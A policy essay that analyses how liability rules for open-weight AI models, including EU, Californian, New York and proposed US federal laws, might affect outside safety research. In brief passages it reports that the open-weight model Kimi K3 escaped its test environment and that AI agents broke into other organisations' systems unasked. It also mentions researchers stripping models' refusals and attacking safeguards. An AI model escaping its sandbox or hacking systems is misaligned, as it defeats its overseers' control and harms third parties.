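Modified open-weight image generators are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, Casper and colleagues report. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which ordinary fine-tuning made models less safe, and standard tests did not always detect the change.

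These costs are hard to separate from the benefits to research. The access that lets a researcher strengthen the feature behind a refusal also lets anyone with the weights weaken it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear how much harm open models add beyond what people could do with closed ones.

The balance need not be the same for every model. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. If developers released small models and withheld the most capable ones, most current interpretability research could continue, because it uses small models. But outsiders could not examine the internals of the models most likely to cause serious harm unless the companies gave them access.

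## Would liability for open models reduce the safety research done on them?

Nobody has yet measured how liability affects the release of open models, so any answer has to draw on what happened with software and other products, the few disputes over AI models so far, and the incentives of the people involved. Liability could do the most damage to safety research if it led developers to keep new models private, but there is little sign that this has happened.

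### Which lessons from open source code carry over?

Large models mostly come from companies. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes Meta's release of its Llama models as a commercial strategy. Outside developers built tools for Llama, the release put pressure on rivals that charged for access, and Meta could attract researchers by letting them be more public about their work. Companies also pay for much of the work on open source software, so large models differ from it in this respect only by degree.

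Cost is a bigger difference between open source software and open models. A programmer can write a useful library in her evenings, but training a large model takes expensive hardware, data and specialists. An October 2024 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, gives development costs and the AI industry's concentration in a few companies as reasons not to rely too heavily on the comparison with software.

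High costs make it harder to replace a developer who leaves. New developers took over about 40% of the abandoned GitHub projects described earlier, because anyone with the code can continue the work. People who have a model's weights can also keep running and adjusting it, but few people could afford to train its successor.

Flaws in a published model are also harder to fix than flaws in a software library. Old copies of both stay in use, but the people running an old library are usually the ones at risk, so they want the fix. Someone who downloaded a model to write fraudulent emails has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

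Misuse is hard to address through product liability, which concerns defects such as a bug that corrupts a user's photographs. A model that writes a convincing fraudulent email is working properly. The victim would probably have to argue that the developer was careless to publish the model, and the developer would reply that the criminal caused the harm. Free hacking tools raise the same problem, but most software libraries do not.

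An "as is" licence still cannot bind someone who never accepted it. A small chance of a large claim can still deter a supplier who earns little from a release, even if the supplier has misunderstood the law.

Rules designed for volunteers also fit many of the people who modify models. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), users have made over 100,000 variants of the company's open Gemma models. A hobbyist can make a variant cheaply, and an exemption for non-commercial work could protect her. It probably wouldn't protect Google, which publishes models as part of its business. The survey found that few volunteers planned to stop contributing because of the CRA, but for the same reason, that finding is a poor guide to what Google's lawyers would advise.

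### Should developers pay for harm they can foresee?

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers of the most advanced AI to pay for harm it causes even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares their work to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he explains that developers do not bear many of the risks they create, such as the risk that a model helps terrorists build a biological weapon. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to charge whoever causes it. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he emphasises harm to people who were never the company's customers, such as pedestrians who share the road with self-driving cars.

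However, an open release also benefits outsiders. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) assumes that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI. This is reasonable for a company that sells access to a model, but a company that publishes weights receives nothing from most of the people who use them, including safety researchers.

Suppose that a release would be worth €10 million to the developer and €50 million to everyone else, and would probably cause €20 million of harm. (These numbers are invented.) The release benefits society overall:

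10 + 50 − 20 = €40 million

But if the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses money by publishing:

10 − 20 = −€10 million

It would therefore keep the model private. A company that earned €30 million by selling access to a similar model would go ahead, even if that model caused just as much harm.

Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) warned that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately. Open developers also have fewer ways to reduce that harm because, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, a developer can always protect a closed model more thoroughly than an open one.

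A negligence rule would be better for the developer in this example. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it lets courts consider the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. If the developer took reasonable precautions and the release was reasonable overall, it would owe nothing. A drawback is that the victims would then bear the €20 million themselves.

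The public benefit of a free model does not excuse carelessness. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi traces special treatment for open source to the discredited doctrine that charities were immune from lawsuits. He argues that open source developers should have to take due care like anyone else. This is compatible with the argument about uncaptured benefits, which is a reason not to hold developers liable for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. That argument is weaker for a company like Meta, which expected to gain a lot from giving its models away.

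Foreseeability alone would be a poor limit on developers' liability. Anyone who publishes weights today can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, so nearly every misuse would count as foreseeable. It would be fairer to consider how much harm the release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models and tools, but evidence on this was limited when Stanford HAI wrote in 2023, and the question is still open.

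Weil accepts that liability alone does not effectively provide public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Safety research on open models is arguably a public good, so if lawmakers adopted strict liability, they might need to fund some open releases separately.

### Would developers withhold their weights?

A developer has reason to keep a model private if publishing it would add more legal risk than the revenue justifies and the developer can profit from the model in another way. AI companies can easily do so by selling access. Chemical companies that had other customers made a similar choice when they stopped supplying implant makers.

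Publishing weights may not add much legal risk in the United States today. Nobel and colleagues argue that it may be the least risky form of openness, even though nobody can undo it. Open source licences disclaim liability, and courts generally refuse compensation for purely financial losses. A developer can also argue that it did not cause the harm, because it had no control over what others did with the model. Courts might treat publishing weights as constitutionally protected speech, though lawyers disagree. A law that narrowed these defences would give developers a much stronger reason to withhold their weights.

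Leading American companies already keep their best models private for reasons other than liability. According to the Manhattan Institute think tank's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), they do not publish even their older flagship models, partly because they fear distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Google and OpenAI have released separate open models instead. If one of these companies stopped releasing open models after a new liability law, it would be hard to tell whether the law or commercial rivalry was responsible.

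The law would probably affect smaller developers more. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, warns that AI companies might be unable to get liability insurance. The richest could cover their own losses, but new competitors might not be able to. Nobel and colleagues have the same concern about community projects. This matters for research because the few developers that publish their training data, such as the makers of OLMo, are not among the richest companies.

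Some models may be too dangerous to publish, so withholding them would not be a loss. But liability is a crude way to select those models, since it may deter a poor developer with a harmless model more than a rich developer with a dangerous one.

### What happened when Google withdrew Gemma

In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented criminal allegations against her. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Gemma produced links to fake news articles when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape.

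On 31 October Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out models. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* quotes Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, which it was never meant for. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface.

Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, one way of using the model on Google's own computers, but the weights were still in circulation. Blackburn objected in a letter of 21 November that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, and that the removal would not stop them. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could shut down its own services, but not the copies on other people's machines.

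Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio had little effect on research that needs the model's weights, because researchers could keep using their downloaded copies. People who had used Gemma only through the website had to switch to the programming interface or run the model themselves. VentureBeat could not establish whether Google had saved the projects people had built on the site, so some users may have lost work.

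Google then released Gemma 4, another set of open models, on 2 April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It was the first Gemma generation under a standard open source licence. Google DeepMind offers versions from before and after the training that teaches the model to follow instructions, so researchers can compare the two. The models were also available in AI Studio, according to TBPN Digest's *Google releases Gemma 4 open models in four sizes under Apache license* (2026).

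When Google released Gemma 4, it was already defending a defamation lawsuit that the activist Robby Starbuck had filed in October 2025. He sued over false statements by several of Google's AI products, including accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refers to the products collectively as "Google AI" and notes that Google had assumed, for the purposes of its motion to dismiss, that an AI system's output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore does little to clarify whether someone who only publishes a model's weights is responsible for the output of copies run by other people.

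Google's response to the Gemma dispute is mild evidence that a rich company will not abandon open releases over a defamation claim, but it does not indicate how a small developer would react, or how Google would react to claims over a model that helped someone kill people. It is unclear whether Google was responding to legal risk or to pressure from a senator.

Gemini, Google's main commercial model, did not invent any allegations when asked the same question. In her letter, Blackburn concluded that Google knew how to prevent false allegations and had released Gemma without the same safeguards. A claimant could use the same comparison to argue negligence, so her argument could matter more in court than the withdrawal itself. Such claims would be awkward for companies with both open and closed models, because claimants could cite the closed models as evidence that better protection was possible.

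### Would hosting sites delete models?

Many people download open models from a few sites such as Hugging Face. If people could sue these sites over the models they host, the sites could easily reduce their risk by deleting any model they had doubts about. A site earns little from most individual models and cannot test them all.

Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold a site liable for foreseeable misuse that it could have prevented, but warn that this might discourage companies from providing an essential service. Under current law, sites do not seem to delete projects too readily. Nobel and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint that Hugging Face refused to remove projects built on datasets containing large amounts of child sexual abuse material.

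A hosting site worried about liability would probably first delete models whose safeguards have been removed. Researchers sometimes use these models to find out what a system can do when it never refuses. They could recreate many of them from the original weights, so deletion would slow their work but rarely make it impossible.

It would be a bigger problem for anyone repeating an experiment. Two versions of a model with similar names can behave differently, and someone may have tampered with a copy from an unofficial source. Researchers could reduce these risks by keeping their own copies and publishing a digital fingerprint of the exact file they used.

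Deletion also doesn't affect copies that people, including criminals, already have. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests a gentler option, in which governments encourage hosting sites to adopt voluntary guidance on the developers who use their services.

### Would researchers stop publishing altered models and tools?

A researcher who studies a model on her own computer supplies nothing to anyone, so she has little reason to fear a claim for damages. But if she publishes an altered model or a program that removes safeguards, someone might use it to cause harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* explains that tort law in principle requires everybody to take reasonable care not to injure others, which would include people who modify models.

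The closest evidence on how researchers might react is the survey in which some security researchers reported avoiding a target because of legal concerns. The comparison is loose because many of them worried about breaking contracts or entering systems without permission. Those concerns apply less to researchers who download public weights, though these researchers have more reason to worry about how others use their results.

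A researcher who fears lawsuits could publish her method and findings but not the altered model. This would do little harm to interpretability research, because others can apply the same method to the same public weights. It would do more harm to research on safeguards. When someone claims that a model resists harmful retraining, other researchers need that model to test the claim, and without it a weak safeguard may go unnoticed.

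Official guidance on publishing altered models could help, because a court might consider it when deciding whether a researcher took reasonable care. It could also be used against a researcher who ignored it, so badly written guidance might frighten people as much as no guidance would.

### Would developers test more, or less?

A developer that expects a negligence claim has a reason to test its model before release, because it may later have to show it was careful. Moderate liability also seems to have increased research spending by American manufacturers in the 1980s.

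Developers currently choose whether to test open models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by retraining it for harmful purposes. It also delayed the release in July 2025 for additional safety work. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI may have tested and delayed its model for reasons other than liability. But once one company has shown that such a test is practical, a court could reasonably ask why another skipped it.

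The same test can also become evidence against the developer. If a company finds that users can easily retrain its model to commit a crime and releases the model anyway, the test report may be the most damaging document in a later lawsuit. Nobel and colleagues warn that internal safety evaluations, usage logs and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) leave a "paper trail" for claimants. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on those companies to discover them.

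Starbuck's case shows how a company's knowledge can count against it. Both sides accept for now that he is a public figure, so he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before Google produced any of the 22 statements he is suing over. Adams allowed him to rely on those letters at this early stage, although Adams had not seen exactly what they said. A red-teamer's email about a dangerous flaw could be used the same way in another case. Some companies might therefore make it harder for outsiders to report problems, though ignoring such reports could also make a company look reckless.

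Developers who avoid testing a model can still be liable for the harm it causes, because in an ordinary negligence case a court can consider what a careful developer would have discovered. Ignorance would protect them even less under Ramakrishnan's proposal. He would let a victim take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

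These incentives conflict, and no study shows which is stronger. Companies would most likely run more of the tests a court would expect, do fewer open-ended investigations, and publish less about both. Outside researchers would then have to repeat work that companies had already done, often with less money and computing power.

Companies would also find it hard to know which tests a court would expect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* objects that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first substantive standards for AI. These standards would develop one lawsuit at a time, probably starting with harms that have an identifiable victim, such as defamation or suicide. A company might then test thoroughly for those harms and neglect deception or sabotage, which safety researchers also worry about.

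Weil acknowledges a similar problem in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. Liability could give companies strong incentives to prevent small accidents that would have served as warnings, without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. His solution is to make punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible in principle, but a court would need to know how the two risks are related, which is one of the things safety researchers are trying to find out.

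### Could researchers switch to older or foreign models?

If liability reduced the supply of new American models, researchers could continue much of their work on older ones, since most interpretability results so far have not depended on the most capable models. But older models become less informative over time, particularly about behaviour that appears only in stronger systems.

If liability made other open models unavailable, Chinese models would be the obvious replacement. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese companies the "global default" for open-weight AI and says developers increasingly start from Qwen or DeepSeek. Chinese models also already lead among open-weight models in academic research.

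This shift was probably not a reaction to liability. The Manhattan Institute attributes it largely to price and to American releases that are too irregular for developers to plan around. Still, researchers evidently could switch models when they had a reason to. American liability rules might also have less influence on a developer in China with few assets in the United States.

Chinese models are better substitutes for some research than for others. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which they were far easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than American ones. A researcher who wants to know why a well-protected model refuses a request may learn little from a poorly protected one. But so many people use Chinese models that their weaknesses are worth studying in their own right.

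American researchers could also lose access to Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute writes that many Americans are uneasy about the security and free-speech drawbacks of models from companies subject to Chinese laws and content rules. If Congress restricted these models and also made American developers liable for misuse, American university laboratories could lose access to new models from both countries.

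### What one missing release would cost

The effect of withholding a single model depends on whether researchers have an alternative. In this invented example, researchers had planned 20 projects on each of two models, and each project would take one person 30 weeks. Model A is an ordinary open-weight model with several close substitutes. Model B is the only model of its kind with public training data. Neither developer releases its model.

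| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that can use another model | 19 | 8 |
| Extra work for each of these | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Projects that become impossible | 1 | 12 |
| Total loss | 19 × 2 + 1 × 30 = 68 weeks | 8 × 2 + 12 × 30 = 376 weeks |
| Share of the 600 planned weeks | 11% | 63% |

The loss is more than five times as large for model B, even though the same number of people wanted to use each model. Download or citation counts would not show this difference.

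The example overstates the loss because people whose projects become impossible would do other useful research instead. But it may understate the time needed to switch models, because interpretability researchers often rely on tools made for a particular model, such as the sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. If replacing those tools took ten weeks per project, the loss from model A would rise to 220 weeks, or 37%.

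The example also assumes that only one developer withdraws. A new liability law would apply to every developer it covered, so model A's substitutes might disappear at the same time. Many ordinary models could then become as hard to replace as model B. Researchers could still use models they had already downloaded, so the shortage would develop gradually.

### Which research would suffer most?

Liability would probably harm safety research most if it led companies to withhold weights, because outsiders cannot study a model they never receive. Evidence from other industries makes withholding plausible, but the Gemma case suggests that a large company facing a limited claim might not do it. Researchers could switch to older or foreign models, which would reduce the loss for several years. If hosting sites deleted models, that would mostly be an inconvenience while other copies existed. Fear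 of publishing altered models would mainly affect work on safeguards. Companies would probably test more in some areas and disclose less, and it is unclear whether safety research would gain or lose overall.

The estimates below are inferences from this evidence, not measurements. They assume a law that makes developers pay for most downstream misuse even if they took reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence rules, the loss of safety research would probably be smaller.

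| Type of research | Main effect of liability | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming through a chat window | Closed models remain available to question | Small |
| Interpretability | Fewer new weights to study | Small at first, larger as existing models age |
| Attacks that use the weights, and safeguards against retraining | Fewer new weights, and fear of publishing altered models | Moderate |
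| Tracing behaviour to training data | Withdrawal of the few developers that publish their data | Large |
| Developers' own safety tests | More routine testing, less disclosure | Unclear |

The estimate for research on training data is the most sensitive to how a law treats small developers. If the makers of fully open models could continue without fear of ruinous claims, most of the estimated loss of this research would disappear, even if larger companies published less.

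## Which rules for open models would protect the research?

To protect safety research, a rule has to keep developers publishing weights and leave researchers free to publish what they make with them. It must also avoid excusing releases that are truly dangerous. Laws and proposals are easier to compare if the same four parties go through each of them:

- A university retrains an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and publishes the altered weights so that others can test safeguards on them.
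- A company gives away a model's weights and sells access to the same model on its own computers.
- A hosting site stores models that other people upload.
- A non-profit publishes tools for someone else's model, including sparse autoencoders and a program that attacks the model's safeguards.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover weights?

The CRA defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. A file of weights contains numbers for a program to read, so it may not be software. But the scripts that developers usually publish with the weights are software. Files in some older weight formats can also contain hidden code that runs when someone opens them.

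For most of the four parties, the answer makes little difference. The university earns nothing from its model, so the model does not count as being on the market. The hosting site does not become a manufacturer merely by storing other people's files. The non-profit's tools are ordinary code and would at most make it a steward, with light duties and no fines. The company's position is the least certain. Under Recital 15, using software as a platform for other paid services is a sign of commercial activity, but the Commission's guidance on free editions suggests that the download would not count as being on the market.

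The CRA would do little about misuse even if it covered every model, because it requires manufacturers to protect their products from attackers, not to stop users from doing harm with them.

### What does the AI Act require of open developers?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates models directly. Developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

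Article 53 lifts the first two duties if the developer publishes the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a free and open source licence. The developer must still publish a summary of the training data. Researchers who trace behaviour to training data would much rather have the data itself, but many open developers used to provide less than a summary.

This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A common way to estimate the calculations is:

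calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The smallest Llama 3.1 model, which many interpretability researchers use, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³

That is about a fourteenth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, is at more than three times the threshold. The heavier duties therefore apply to models that few academics can afford to run, and most current research uses models well below the threshold.

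The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these rules cover when someone who alters a model becomes responsible for it as a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. As a rough test, the alteration must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the small Llama model, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. Retraining it on 100 million tokens would take the university about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations, 50,000 times less than that threshold, so by this test the university would not become a provider.

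The computing limit exempts the university, but it also exempts people with worse intentions. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, so someone who does it to the most capable open model in the world will also stay far below the limit. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model has become, although it is a reasonable measure of how much work the modifier has done.

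The Act's preamble denies the open source exemption to developers who charge for a model or monetise it in other ways, and the guidelines also explain what counts as monetisation. A developer loses the exemption if it lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses, or if people can reach the model only through a platform that charges them or shows them advertising. Optional paid services do not count if anyone can still download the model and use it fully for free. The company that gives away weights and sells hosted access should therefore keep its exemption, unless its model crosses the systemic-risk threshold.

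A university that trained its own general-purpose model and released it for research or non-commercial use only could not rely on the open-source exemption in Article 53, because the guidelines do not count such a licence as open source. The same licence would help it under Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If the university let anyone build the model into a product, the model would qualify as open source, but the university would find it hard to argue that research was the sole purpose. It should decide which exemption it wants before it picks a licence. It may need neither, since the Act's duties for models apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

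Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The exclusion should cover nearly everything the university does to a downloaded model in its own laboratory.

The rules place even less of a burden on the hosting site and the non-profit. Under the guidelines, a model's provider is whoever developed and uploaded it, not the site that stores it. The duties for general-purpose models do not cover separate tools, and Article 25 exempts makers of open source tools from the written agreements that other suppliers must sign with makers of high-risk AI systems.

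None of this protects anyone from a claim for damages. The Product Liability Directive's exemption could cover the university and the non-profit, but probably not the company.

### What did critics get right about California's SB 1047?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to stop them from causing or materially enabling "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general would have enforced it.

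Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that August that the bill would punish the original developer when somebody else misused a model. She also objected to its "kill switch" requirement, arguing that it would deter people from building on open models that might later shut down.

The final wording supports only part of this. Developers had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not those on other people's machines. They had to take reasonable care, and harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. But Li was right that the original developer was generally responsible for altered copies. The exception was copies that someone else had spent more than $10 million retraining.

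The university would have been safe under SB 1047, because removing a model's refusals costs less than $10 million. The company would have carried the risk for both its own version and the university's. Such a rule protects researchers who publish altered models, but it gives companies a reason not to publish the originals.

### What do the state laws require now?

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It drops the duty of reasonable care and focuses on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and all developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Victims cannot sue for damages under the law, but if a company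 ignored its published framework, that would be useful evidence for a negligence claim.

SB 53 covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. That is almost 140 times as many as were used to train the small Llama model. A university that retrains someone else's model is not covered, because it has not used that much computing power itself. The law applies to open releases, since "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify.

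Giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. This exception could directly help researchers, because a company can let outsiders examine a model before release without first publishing the report that a public release requires. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) points out that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

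New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it has the same revenue threshold as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These state laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

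These sums are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and none of the three laws makes publishing weights more expensive than selling access. The laws are therefore unlikely to reduce the supply of open models. The university, the hosting site and the non-profit have no duties under these laws unless they also train frontier models.

Open source developers won changes to a California law in 2026, though the law concerned children's ages rather than AI. The Digital Age Assurance Act required operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age range to apps. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that the act also seemed to make people who contributed code responsible for complying, and that many volunteer-run systems do not have central user accounts. Lawmakers revised it to cover finished consumer products rather than components, and excluded anyone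 who distributes an operating system or app under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it.

This exemption depends on the licence, whereas the CRA's depends on whether the software is monetised. If lawmakers copied the licence-based exemption for AI, the company with paid hosting would qualify as easily as the university. That would help the supply of weights, but a large developer could then avoid a safety rule by choosing a permissive licence, the loophole the Open Source Initiative warned about in 2023. The risk is smaller for age checks, where the worst outcome is that some devices don't report a child's age.

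### Who would pay under the federal proposals?

Congress has not passed a liability law for AI, but several members proposed one in the autumn of 2026, partly in response to AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil fears an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law would leave nobody to pay for the harm. The Trump administration has also argued for relying on liability, but it prefers existing law to new rules.

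Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. This standard resembles negligence, and a developer that had filtered dangerous material out of the training data would have a decent defense.

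The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in draft on 7 October, is stricter. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims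 could sue over a breach of the duty or only the government could enforce it.

The SAFE AI Act is the most detailed of these proposals. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The outline proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, and that the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

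The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply product liability to the most advanced models because courts have treated software and AI inconsistently.

Slater complains that safety proposals too often assume one company controls everything that happens to its product. The table applies that complaint to two cases. In one, a fraudster uses downloaded weights to write scam emails. In the other, a business builds an agent on the same weights, and the agent breaks into a stranger's website without anyone asking it to. The answers are inferred from how each proposal describes liability, and final texts could change them.

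| Proposal | What makes the developer liable | The fraudster's emails | The agent's break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | No reasonable limits on hacking skills | No | Yes, if the limits were unreasonable |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm by its AI agents, even with reasonable care | Probably not | Yes, if it counts as the agent's developer |
| Senate duty of care | Possibly a failure to design against catastrophe | No | Only if the result was catastrophic |
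| SAFE AI Act draft | Unintended actions by its models | Probably not | Probably |
| Future of Life Institute bill | A defective model | Only if the model was defective | Probably, if a defect caused it |

These proposals would therefore not make developers pay for every crime committed with their models, since a model that writes a scam on request has not done anything unintended. But the concern is justified for agents. The business that builds an agent chooses which tools it can use and whether a person has to approve its actions, and the developer of the weights may never have heard of the business. A law that holds the developer strictly liable for a break-in by the agent would make the developer pay for the business's choices.

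The wording on altered models matters just as much. According to the summary by Future of Life Institute (2026), the developer counts as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. The university's change is substantial because its version no longer refuses anything, but it is also foreseeable because people routinely do this to open models. The original developer would therefore still be the manufacturer of the university's version. If the bill said "or" instead of "and", a substantial change alone would end the developer's responsibility.

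The same bill would let victims hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. A hosting site that counted as a distributor might have to pay, then fail to recover the money because it could not find the uploader. The bill would also void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability to others, so the developer could not use its licence to shift that liability. Of all the proposals, this one would probably give a company the strongest reason to keep its next model private.

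The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, has one section on the liability of developers and another on the liability of deployers, the businesses that put AI systems to use. Separating the two roles suits open models better, provided that a researcher who publishes an altered model for study is not automatically liable as the developer for everything the original model can do.

### What did the industry ask for?

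In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese ones. Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations eventually signed. The signatories asked lawmakers to address real risks with targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days, and that Anthropic did not sign.

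Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban. According to *Responsibility follows control*, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The two sides argued about when a government may restrict a release and said much less about who should compensate a victim. A government could therefore accept everything in the letter and still pass a strict liability law that stopped companies from publishing weights.

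Six designs come up in this debate or follow from the European rules. They would affect the four parties differently:

| Design | University's altered model | Company's free weights | Hosting site | Non-profit's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt unmonetised models | Protected | Depends on how the law treats paid hosting | Needs its own rule | Protected |
| Make hosts stewards | More likely to stay online | More likely to stay online | Light duties, no fines | More likely to stay online |
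| Responsibility according to control | Answers for its own changes | Answers for testing and the decision to publish | Answers for file integrity | Answers for the tools |
| Capability threshold | Protected if the original is below it | Protected below it, tested or blocked above it | May have to remove models above it | Mostly unaffected |
| Antitrust relief in return for releases | More models to work on | Must publish on a schedule | More models to host | More models to support |
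| Safe harbour for testers | Can test the company's hosted model | Gives up some claims against testers | Little change | Can test the company's hosted model |

### Would the CRA's compromise work for models?

A liability exemption for models that nobody monetises would, with few drawbacks, protect universities and non-profits, which are the least able to pay for a lawyer. They would also know before publishing whether they were exempt, which matters because many people overestimate their legal risk.

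Whether a developer makes money from a model is a poor indicator of how dangerous the model is. The CRA can exempt a hobbyist who writes an image library because a camera company that uses the library has to check it. Nobody does that check when a criminal downloads a model. A rich developer could qualify for the exemption by giving a model away, however dangerous it was. The AI Act withdraws its exemption for open models above a threshold, and an exemption from liability would need a similar limit.

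MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes a related case against exempting open models from safety reviews, as the Trump administration's voluntary programme apparently did in August. He points out that the open-weight Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, much as closed models have. He also rejects the argument that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them. He argues that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning or imitating those models.

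That comparison is weak, since a company can cut off a customer who misuses its fine-tuning service but can't cut off someone with a copy of the weights. His conclusion still holds, because many businesses run open models more or less as they come, so a test before release can prevent accidents even if it can't stop a determined criminal. A review would also give researchers more information about the model. These are reasons to test open models, but not to make their developers pay for all later harm.

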